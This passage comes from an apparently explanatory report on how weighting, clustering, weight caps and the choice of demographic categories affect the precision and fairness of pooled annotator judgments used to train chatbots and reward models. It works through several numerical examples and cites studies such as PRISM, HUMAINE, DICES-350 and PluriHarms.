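A developer who plans to give the minority half the influence can recruit more of its members. With 1,000 annotators in total, the standard errors depend on how many belong to the minority:

| Minority annotators | Majority annotators | Error with population shares | Error with equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 70 | 930 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |
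| 200 | 800 | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |

With 500 annotators from each group, the developer can be confident that the equal-influence result is above 50%. But the population estimate becomes less precise, because the majority is 95% of the population and the pool now has only half as many annotators from it.

The standard error is smallest when the number of annotators from each group is proportional to $Q_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$, the group's intended share multiplied by the standard deviation of its judgments. The best pool has about 44 minority members for population shares and about 466 for equal influence. The developer therefore has to choose the shares before recruiting anyone. Shares chosen afterwards can be just as fair, but the resulting estimate may be very imprecise.

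A developer who is undecided could recruit 200 minority members. This loses almost no precision if the developer later chooses population shares, and cuts the error by nearly two-thirds if the developer chooses equal influence. Pew made a similar choice in its 2016 survey. Weighting the Hispanic respondents back down from 24% to 15% has a design effect of only about 1.05, so Pew lost the equivalent of about 100 of its 2,245 respondents on national questions. In return, it interviewed about 200 more Hispanic people than a proportionate sample would have included.

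If the intended shares differ between topics, the developer can assign each topic's questions accordingly. The developer could send questions about insults to equal numbers of annotators from both groups, and questions about medication doses to a pool that matches the population.

### Copied labels

Copying labels changes a group's influence as weights do, and it costs the same precision. The corrected data in the PAIR simulation appear to contain twelve labels per tweet, but three of them are copies. In Kish's formula they are six labels with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2, so the effective number is

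$$\frac{(6 \times 1 + 3 \times 2)^2}{6 \times 1^2 + 3 \times 2^2} = \frac{144}{18} = 8$$

The nine real labels give the same precision as eight equally weighted labels, and the copies add no information. A program that treats all twelve as coming from separate people would report a standard error about 18% too small.

The mistake grows with the number of copies. The 400 labels copied from the earlier pool of 100 annotators have an effective sample size of 70, so a program that treats them as 400 independent labels would report less than half the true standard error. Copying labels before setting aside test data can also make a model look better than it is, because the test may include labels the model saw in training.

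### Many ratings from one person

Kish's assumption of independence fails when one person supplies several ratings. Someone who likes cautious answers will tend to choose them again and again, so the tenth choice tells the developer less than the first. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If each person supplies $m$ judgments, the design effect from this clustering is

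$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2 and the developer can afford 2,000 judgments. If 100 people supply 20 each, the design effect is 4.8 and the data are worth about 417 independent judgments. If 1,000 people supply 2 each, the design effect is 1.2 and the data are worth about 1,667. One person's judgments are never worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ones, or five here, however many they make.

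This affects the choice between counting each comparison equally and counting each person equally. One annotator's 200 comparisons provide about as much information as 4.9 independent ones, and another annotator's 10 provide about as much as 3.6. The first annotator has provided 1.4 times as much information as the second, but counting every comparison equally would give the first 20 times the influence.

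Averaging within people first can therefore improve precision as well as fairness. In the invented pool of 50 people with 200 comparisons each and 50 with 10 each, the effective number of comparisons depends on $\rho$:

| Correlation within a person | Every comparison counts equally | Every person counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,500 | about 1,900 |
| 0.05 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.2 | about 270 | about 410 |

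If each annotator's choices are uncorrelated with one another, counting annotators equally wastes most of the work of the busiest ones. When the correlation $\rho$ between an annotator's choices is above about 0.05, counting annotators equally gives a more precise result than counting choices equally. A developer can estimate $\rho$ from the data, and it will probably be higher on matters of taste or offence than on factual questions.

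Unequal weights and clustering both reduce precision, and their design effects roughly multiply. If everyone in the pool of 980 and 20 made ten comparisons, the developer would have 10,000. With $\rho$ at 0.2 and equal influence for the two groups, the combined design effect would be about 12.8 × 2.8, or 36, so the 10,000 comparisons would give about as much precision as 280 independent, equally weighted ones.

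No simple formula gives the uncertainty of a trained model, but a developer can estimate it with the bootstrap, which Arletti and colleagues describe as common practice for raked surveys. The developer draws a new pool of people at random from the existing one, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, then repeats the whole calculation, including the weights. Doing this hundreds of times shows how much the result varies. The developer has to draw each person with all their comparisons, because drawing single comparisons would treat them as independent. For a reward model, every repetition means training again, so a developer may only be able to run a few dozen on a small model.

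### Capping large weights

Survey researchers often limit the largest weights, a practice called trimming. Arletti and colleagues recommend it when raking produces very high or very low weights. Song and Hong report that South Korean standards for election polls allow weighting ratios between 0.7 and 1.5 for sex, age group and region. If all the weights in a pool lay between those limits and averaged 1, the design effect could not exceed 1.15.

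A developer can also build the limit on weights into the calculation. Barratt and colleagues propose a method that balances matching the population against keeping the weights nearly equal, with a setting that controls the trade-off. The developer could, for example, require every weight to be between half and twice an equal weight, and accept any share of women between 49% and 51% instead of exactly 50%.

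Capping a correction factor reduces random error but introduces some bias. Suppose the pool has only 2 minority annotators instead of 20. Matching the population requires giving each of them a weight of 25. If the developer caps the weight at 10, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 5% to 2.1%, and the result moves towards the majority's view.

This exchange reduces total error only if the minority's views are close enough to the majority's. If 40% of the minority would call the answer harmful, compared with 30% of the majority, the bias is only 0.3 points, and the total error (the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance) falls from 2.2 points to 1.6. If 80% of the minority would, the bias is 1.5 points and the total error rises slightly, from 2.0 to 2.1. With only two minority annotators, the developer can't reliably tell which case applies.

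Capping a normative weight is different because it takes away influence the group was deliberately given. If a cap reduces the equal-influence weight of each of the 20 minority annotators from 25 to 5 and the majority's weights stay at 0.51, the minority's total weight is 100 and the majority's is 500. The minority's share drops from 50% to 17%, the result drops from 55% to 38%, and the developer no longer blocks the answer.

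The cap lowers the standard error from 4.5 points to 1.9, but it does so by giving the minority 17% of the influence instead of the share the developer chose. When weights correct a sample to match a population, a cap can bring the estimate closer to the true population value. Here the chosen share defines what is being estimated, so the capped result is a more precise estimate of a different quantity.

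In a pool with 200 minority annotators, equal influence requires a weight of only 2.5 for each of them, so the same cap of 5 would change nothing and the minority would keep half the influence. Under the cap, the group's influence would therefore depend on how many of its members the developer recruited. Standard weighting software may cap the whole weight without distinguishing the two factors, so a developer could change the group's influence without noticing.

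A developer who wants to limit extreme weights can cap them within each group and then rescale, so that the group's total stays at the chosen share. In the minority with four older members, the age correction gives each older member 2.5 times the group's average weight and each younger member 0.625 times. Capping the older members' weight at 1.5 times the average and then restoring the minority's total to 50% reduces the standard error from 6.6 points to 5.4, but older people then have 37.5% of the minority's influence instead of half. If the error is still too large, the developer can either recruit more minority members or announce a smaller share.

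### When weights improve precision

*Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) shows that weights can make an estimate more precise if the characteristic used for weighting predicts people's answers. Kish's formula therefore oversimplifies when it implies that unequal weights always reduce precision.

Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 10% of one and 90% of the other would call an answer harmful. A random sample of 100 people might contain 55 from the first group and 45 from the second. The unweighted result would then be 46% instead of 50%, but weighting each group to half removes this error. The weights reduce the standard error from 5 points to about 3, which is as good as increasing the sample to about 280 people. If the same share of each group would call the answer harmful, an uneven sample would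 cause no error and the weights would only add noise.

Little and Vartivarian studied weights that correct for people who don't respond to a survey, but their reasoning also covers post-stratification. They distinguish four cases:

| | Characteristic doesn't predict the answers | Characteristic predicts the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't predict who responds** | Little effect | Random error falls |
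| **Predicts who responds** | Random error rises, with no reduction in bias | Bias and random error both tend to fall |

They tested this in simulations where about half of those sampled responded and the average answer was about 26. With samples of 400, weighting by a characteristic that strongly predicted the answers but was only weakly related to who responded reduced the typical error from 1.15 to 0.82. Some of this improvement came from lower bias, but the random part of the error also fell, from about 1.04 to 0.82. Kish's formula gave a weighted error of 1.05, more than a quarter too high.

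When the characteristic strongly predicted both the answers and who responded, the unweighted error was 7.0, almost all of it bias, and weighting cut it to 1.06. The random error rose slightly, from about 0.98, so weighting does not always reduce both bias and random error. When the characteristic predicted who responded but not the answers, weighting raised the typical error from 1.07 to 1.66.

Little and Vartivarian conclude that it matters more for the characteristics used in weighting to predict the answers than to predict who responds. For an annotator pool, this favours characteristics related to the judgments over those on which the pool looks most lopsided. But a developer usually gives each annotator the same weight on every question, so weights based on religion might make the result more precise for a joke about priests and less precise for a question about computer code.

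One solution tested was to estimate the total error for each outcome with and without weights, then use the version with the lower estimated error. This worked well where weighting helped. In the case where weighting only added noise, this method reduced the error from 1.66 with weights to 1.41, still well above the 1.07 without weights, because a single sample often couldn't show which version was better.

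None of this avoids the large standard error that comes with equal influence. The unweighted 31% is more precise than the 55%, but it can't replace that estimate, because it measures opinion in the pool as it is, rather than with each group given half the influence.

### Weights inside a trained classifier

The calculations so far concern averages. When a developer uses weights to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, their effect also depends on the classifier's inputs. If the inputs include each annotator's group, the classifier can predict 30% for the majority and 80% for the minority, whatever weights the groups have. The weights matter when the classifier has to make one prediction for both groups.

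Some fairness methods give people in the same group different weights depending on their labels. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common one. Each record of a person with group $s$ and label $c$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s \text{ and } c)}$$

The numerator is how common the combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Unlike survey weights, these weights leave each group's total weight, and so its share of the influence, unchanged. They give every group the same proportion of positive labels.

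Ionescu and colleagues simulated medical data in which 20% of people belonged to a minority group. A condition affected 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority. They trained classifiers on 7,000 people, tested them on another 3,000, and repeated this 3,000 times. Logistic regression (a standard statistical classifier) missed 30.7% of the minority's cases without weights and 36.8% with them, an increase of about 82 missed cases per 10,000 minority members.

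Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the rise in the minority's missed-case rate. The usual fairness measure improved because the gap between the two groups' missed-case rates shrank, but about three-quarters of that improvement came from the minority's rate getting worse. The pattern held for six types of classifier, with the minority's rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points.

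The method harms small groups more because its weights pull each group's predictions towards the overall rate. In this example the overall rate is 10.7%, closer to the majority's 10% than to the minority's 13.5%. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its missed-case rate rose by only 2 points. When the minority had the lower rate, the method helped it, reducing its missed-case rate by 11 points.

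The simulations assumed that the labels were correct. Ionescu and colleagues point out that if doctors had failed to diagnose some of a group's cases, raising that group's predicted risk could correct a mistake. They didn't test the method on real data, and the classifiers were given each person's group, information that developers often remove.

The groups in the study are the people a prediction is about, but a developer could apply the same formula to groups of annotators. In the chatbot example, 31% of all labels are "harmful". The formula would give each minority annotator who said "harmful" a weight of 0.31/0.8, or about 0.39, and each who said "not harmful" a weight of 0.69/0.2, or 3.45. The minority would keep its 2% of the influence, but its weighted rate of "harmful" labels would fall from 80% to 31%. The majority's weighted rate would also be 31%, so a method presented as a correction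 for bias would remove the minority's disagreement with the majority from the training data.

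## How the choice of demographic categories shapes the result

A developer can weight only the groups that appear in the records. If nobody asked annotators about their religion, the developer cannot correct a shortage of religious people or give them extra influence, and may never find out that there was a shortage. Researchers seldom have a free choice of categories and usually use the ones that a census or recruitment platform already records.

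### Where the categories come from

Kirk and colleagues matched PRISM's two national samples on age, ethnicity and gender because those were the characteristics they could get matched samples for. Sana and colleagues used seven characteristics for their lottery. Most of their targets came from the US Census Bureau, but they had to use a Pew survey for religion. Petrova and colleagues used age, ethnicity and politics for HUMAINE, but not gender or education.

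Researchers also have to decide how to fit people into the categories. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list covers how people around the world see themselves. The researchers then sorted these descriptions into broad groups by hand. HUMAINE uses different ethnic groups in its two countries: Hispanic, Asian, African American and White in the US, and Asian, Black, White and Other in the UK. A Hispanic participant therefore belongs to a named group in the US but would probably fall under "Other" in the UK.

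An "Other" category with no quota can leave a group's influence to chance. Sana and colleagues set no quotas for "Other" or "Prefer not to say" because sparse or ambiguous answers might have made it impossible to form a panel. Suppose 5% of the population belongs to religions recorded as "Other". The named religions have a combined target of 95%, but each can miss its own target by up to a tenth, so together they can fill between 85.5% and 100% of the panel. That leaves between 0% and 14.5% for people recorded as "Other", and the upper figure is nearly three times their share of the population.

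### Splitting a group in two

HUMAINE has three age bands: 18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over. If a developer gave each band equal influence, people aged 55 and over would have a third of the total. Splitting them into two bands, 55 to 69 and 70 and over, would raise their combined influence to half. Under population weights, their influence would stay at 39%, the share used in the earlier HUMAINE example.

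Suppose 70% of the youngest age group, 60% of the middle group and 30% of people aged 55 and over would let a chatbot tell a certain joke.

| How the developer combines the bands | Influence of people aged 55 and over | Support for the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares, three bands | 39% | 51.1% |
| Population shares, four bands | 39% | 51.1% |
| Equal influence, three bands | 33% | 53.3% |
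| Equal influence, four bands | 50% | 47.5% |

With equal influence, drawing a line at age 70 turns a majority for the joke into a majority against it, although nobody has changed their mind. In general, if $K$ groups have equal influence and a developer divides one of them into $m$ parts, that group's combined share rises from $1/K$ to

$$\frac{m}{K+m-1}$$

Five bands for people aged 55 and over would give them 5/7 of the influence, or 71%.

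When every group has equal influence, dividing one group into several increases its combined share and reduces the share of each other group. HUMAINE's four ethnic groups in the UK would each have 25%. If a developer divided the Asian group into three, perhaps to respect real differences between communities, Asian people's combined share would rise to 50%, and the share of each other group, including Black people, would fall to about 17%.

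A developer can prevent this by first fixing each broad group's share and then dividing it among the subgroups. The two older age bands would then get a sixth each. But the developer still has to decide which groups deserve equal weight. The European Parliament can start from member states with settled borders, but nothing about age makes 55 a better dividing line than 60.

### Finer bands and missing characteristics

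Population matching has a different weakness, which is that its result depends on whether the bands separate people who judge differently. The number of bands doesn't matter in itself.

The table assumed that people aged 55 to 69 and people aged 70 and over would allow the joke at the same rate. If instead 35% of those aged 55 to 69 and 10% of those aged 70 and over would allow it, and four-fifths of the pool's older annotators are under 70, then 30% of the older annotators would still allow it, as in the example. But the two groups make up 24% and 15% of adults in the population, so the real figure for everyone aged 55 and over is about 25%. Matching on four age bands instead of three lowers the overall result from 51.1% to 49.3%. Unlike the change under equal influence, this one corrects a mistake in the estimate.

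Leaving out a whole characteristic can distort the result more. In the earlier pool of 100 annotators, 50% preferred the longer answer. Matching on age alone raises this to 56.7%, matching on education alone raises it to 56.3%, and matching on both raises it to 61%. A developer who had never recorded education would report 56.7%, which is more than 4 points too low, and could not detect the error from the data.

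Education may well matter for judgments of harm. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. More educated people gave lower ratings, as did men and liberals, while people who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ones. Ethnicity did not predict the ratings on its own. PRISM's participants skew towards the educated, so if the same pattern held there, its national samples matched the population on ethnicity, which had little effect, and missed education, which mattered. Nobody has measured how much PRISM's results would change if researchers also adjusted for education.

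The finding about education is less certain than 15,000 ratings might make it seem. The statistical model accounted for differences between requests, but apparently not for each person's tendency to rate high or low. It could therefore have treated 150 ratings from one lenient graduate as 150 independent pieces of evidence about graduates.

Annotators' personal tendencies can make a big difference to the demographic effects a study finds. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed datasets of offensive and hateful comments with a model that accounts for each annotator's personal tendency. In two of them, POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own. An earlier study of POPQUORN had reported demographic differences, and Maurer and colleagues think these may have disappeared because their model includes personal tendencies.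 Their method also pushes weak effects towards zero, so small differences could still exist.

Some effects appeared only for certain comments. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised ratings more among older annotators than among younger ones. Effects also varied considerably between datasets, so a developer can't safely assume that the characteristics that mattered in someone else's data will matter in their own.

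### How much do demographics explain?

In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues measured group differences by comparing each of 28 language models' rank within a group with its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Older people also declared ties more often, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest band.

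Age therefore mattered most of the three characteristics, though gender or education might have mattered as much. The shifts in rank may also overstate the differences in taste, because many of the lower-ranked models were almost tied, and a tiny difference, or chance, can move one several places.

Demographics play a much smaller role in studies of individual judgments. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, used three datasets to study why people judge the same text differently. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of this variation in any dataset, and in two of them the maximum was below 3%. Pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same demographic group raised that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

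In *PluriHarms*, demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. These percentages are shares of all variation, including the differences between mild and dangerous requests, so they can't be compared with the 6.2%. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also found weak links in labels of posts about US elections. The association between political affiliation and labelling a post "Conspiracy" was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

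Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Orlikowski and colleagues built a model with a separate component for each demographic group. It predicted annotators' labels no better than a model without groups or one with randomly shuffled groups. They concluded that demographics could not explain how people annotate. The 2026 paper argues that single characteristics are too crude, and reports that richer combinations of them contribute substantially.

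### Why groups can differ when individuals are hard to predict

Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to assume that a person holds the average view of their group. The reverse mistake is to conclude that groups hardly differ because membership says little about any one person. Suppose a share $s$ of people belongs to one group, and the two groups say "harmful" with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $\bar p$ is the overall frequency, group membership explains this share of the variation:

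$$\frac{s(1-s)(p_1-p_2)^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

| Groups | Difference between the groups | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, 40% and 60% say "harmful" | 20 points | 4% |
| Two equal groups, 30% and 80% | 50 points | 25% |
| Majority of 95% at 30%, minority of 5% at 80% | 50 points | 5% |

The last row shows the running example. The gap there is 50 points, but it explains only about 5% of the variation because so few people belong to the minority. A low percentage is therefore poor evidence that a small group agrees with everyone else.

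The groups also differ more than the agreement figures suggest. With two equal groups, agreement within groups exceeds agreement between them by $(p_1-p_2)^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each group calls something offensive. A 3.1-point difference in agreement would therefore correspond to a gap of about 18 points between those rates. Moving 20% of the total influence from one group to the other would change the result by 3.6 points.

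Wang and colleagues explain why averaging brings such differences out. If $\hat y$ is a model's average prediction for $n$ people, $y$ their actual average and $p$ the average expected from their characteristics, then

$$E\left[(\hat y-y)^2\right]=E\left[(\hat y-p)^2\right]+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual judgments that demographics can't explain. Knowing people's groups can reduce the first term, while the second shrinks only as $n$ grows.

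For the two equal groups at 40% and 60%, a model that doesn't use group membership predicts 50% for everyone, and its average squared error on individuals is 0.25. Using group membership lowers that error only slightly, to 0.24. But when the model predicts the average of 100 people from one group, using group membership lowers the error from 0.0124 to 0.0024, a reduction of about four-fifths.

In tests, giving language models each annotator's demographics and asking them to reason about these barely changed their accuracy on individuals (58.8% instead of 58.7%), but reduced their squared error for whole populations by a third. Some of that improvement may not come from real group differences. A model that sees only the text has little reason to vary its yes-or-no answer between annotators, so its average may be near 0% or 100%, and almost any variation would bring that average closer to the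 views of a divided public.

Weighting can help as long as group averages differ, even if demographics predict individual annotators' labels poorly. Its effect is limited, though, because most disagreement is between annotators in the same demographic cell, and demographic weights can't correct a bias in which members of a cell annotate.

Because members of a group differ, normative weighting often gives extra influence to people who don't share the view or experience that justified it. If 60% of a group would call an answer harmful, 40% of the group's extra influence goes to members who wouldn't. A developer who wants to hear from people with experience of online abuse could ask annotators about that experience directly. In *PluriHarms*, such experience was one of the strongest predictors of the ratings. Group membership may be more useful when the content concerns the group itself. *Beyond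 Demographics* (2025) notes that demographic effects seem strongest then, such as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic content.

### Combined groups

Two characteristics can matter together when neither seems to matter alone. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured this by comparing how much a group's members agree with each other and with everyone else:

$$\text{group association index}=\frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with people outside it}}$$

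An index of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher index suggests a shared perspective, and a lower one means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other. The researchers corrected both kinds of agreement for chance, so an agreement score of 0 is what random answers would give and a score of 1 is perfect agreement.

They applied the index to DICES-350, in which 104 annotators in the US judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe.

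| Annotators | Number | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age had a clear association by itself. White men, however, agreed with each other unusually often, mostly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Agreement among White women was unusually low. A developer who treated White annotators as one group would average these two patterns, and the result would depend on the share who were men.

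To check whether their results could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and counted how often the shuffled groups produced a result as extreme as the real one. Of the combined groups in the table, only White men still had a statistically significant result after a correction for testing so many groups, and that result is based on only nine people. Agreement was also low within every group.

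An index below 1 weakens some reasons for giving a group extra influence more than others. If Asian women share no particular perspective on these conversations, there is little support for the argument that they recognise harms in them that other people miss. They could still have more at stake in the outcome, since people with the same stakes can disagree about what to do.

The important categories also changed with the task. In a second dataset, 4,309 people from eight world regions judged whether social media comments were offensive, and age did matter. Among the gender categories, people who identified as neither men nor women had the highest index, 2.17, but there were only 41 of them, and the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, a distinctive group can be missing from population targets. The census data for PRISM, for example, had no non-binary category.

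Matching characteristics separately can miss a combined group entirely. Suppose half of a population are women and half are over forty, and an annotator pool has the same proportions, but all its older annotators are men. Every margin already matches, so raking leaves all the weights at 1, and older women have no influence. Recruiting for each combination would prevent this, but the number of people in each combination quickly becomes small as characteristics are added. DICES-350 aimed for roughly equal numbers in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, but after unreliable annotators were removed, one combination had 18 people and another had 2.

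Far larger studies have the same problem. HUMAINE's three characteristics make 96 combinations across the two countries. Although the study had more than 23,000 participants, half of these combinations had about 105 observations or fewer. Only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK. With a tie rate of 10% in that group, chance alone would typically shift the observed rate by about 6 percentage points. Adding gender in two categories and education in three would make 576 combinations, with an average of about 41 participants each.

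Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a small, very diverse pool of annotators who all judge the same items, to find out which characteristics to recruit for. This could save a developer from dividing people by characteristics that make no difference to their judgments. But a search through dozens of groups will turn up some differences by chance, so the developer should confirm the choice with new annotators. Fixing the categories before seeing how they change the combined result would also prevent the developer from picking the ones that give a convenient answer.

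### Matching attitudes or patterns of judgment

If attitudes predict judgments better than demographics do, a developer could match on attitudes instead. Maurer and colleagues found that annotators' attitudes, such as whether they consider hate speech a problem, played a strong role in their datasets. In Pew's tests of opt-in surveys, adjusting for political characteristics reduced error much more than adjusting for demographics did.

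Suppose 60% of annotators but 40% of adults worry about online hate. Suppose also that 80% of worried people and 40% of the rest would call an answer harmful. Without weighting, 64% of the annotators would call it harmful. Weighting them to match the share of adults who worry would lower this to 56%, even if the pool already matched the population on age and ethnicity.

No census counts people who worry about online hate, so the 40% has to come from a survey. The figure needn't be exact, since a 3-point error in the survey moves the result by only 1.2 points. But the survey has to avoid the annotator pool's own bias, and another group of paid volunteers might worry about online hate just as much as the annotators do. The developer also has to ask annotators the survey's question in the same words, preferably before they start reading hateful comments.

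Attitudes are a worse basis for normative weighting. Giving extra influence to people who consider hate speech a serious problem comes close to deciding the result in advance. A developer who wants a stricter filter could openly set a stricter threshold.

Another option is to group people by how they judge, as Chakraborty and colleagues did when they sorted annotators by which reward model best predicted their choices. These groups differ in their judgments by design. But only people who have annotated can be sorted this way, so nobody knows how common each type is in the population. The developer knows $S$ and can choose $Q$, but without $P$ cannot separate the correction factor from the influence factor. Estimating each type's population share from age and education would again rely on the weak link between demographics and judgments.

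The developer also chooses how many types to look for, so giving each type equal influence is as arbitrary as giving each age band equal influence. One of the types might also consist of annotators who click at random.

A developer who wants to serve individuals may not need demographic groups. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 either 100 of a person's own ratings or all annotators' average ratings for the same requests, and asked it to predict that person's other ratings. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on the 100-point scale when it had the person's own ratings and by 25.4 when it had the averages. Such predictions could help a chatbot adapt to its user, but they can't show how much influence each person should have over a rule that applies to everyone.

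### The privacy cost of better categories

All these methods require annotators to reveal something about themselves. PRISM links each participant's age, ethnicity, religion, employment and other details to their conversations about values and controversial topics. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked for identifying information and prohibited users of the data from identifying anyone, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Sana and colleagues, who used this data, warn that training on demographic data also creates a risk of misuse.

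More detailed categories make people easier to identify. Seven characteristics with only three categories each make 2,187 combinations, more than the 1,394 people in the sortition pool, so some people are likely to be the only ones with their combination. A person's weight can also help identify them. In the earlier example with 20 minority annotators, anyone with a weight of 62.5 must be one of the four older members. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the groups' shares instead of each person's weight, and by having a separate team hold the demographic records and calculate the weights.

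Annotators can protect themselves by declining to answer demographic questions, but they may lose influence, depending on how the researchers handle missing answers. Maurer and colleagues removed people who preferred not to answer. HUMAINE's model keeps such people but applies no adjustment for the missing characteristic.

People who fear abuse may be the least willing to say which group they belong to. Suppose five of the 20 minority annotators, all of whom called the chatbot answer harmful, don't disclose their group, and the developer counts them with the majority. Of the 15 annotators still recorded as minority members, 11 called it harmful, so the group's share falls from 80% to 73%. If the two groups have equal influence, the overall result falls from 55% to 52%.
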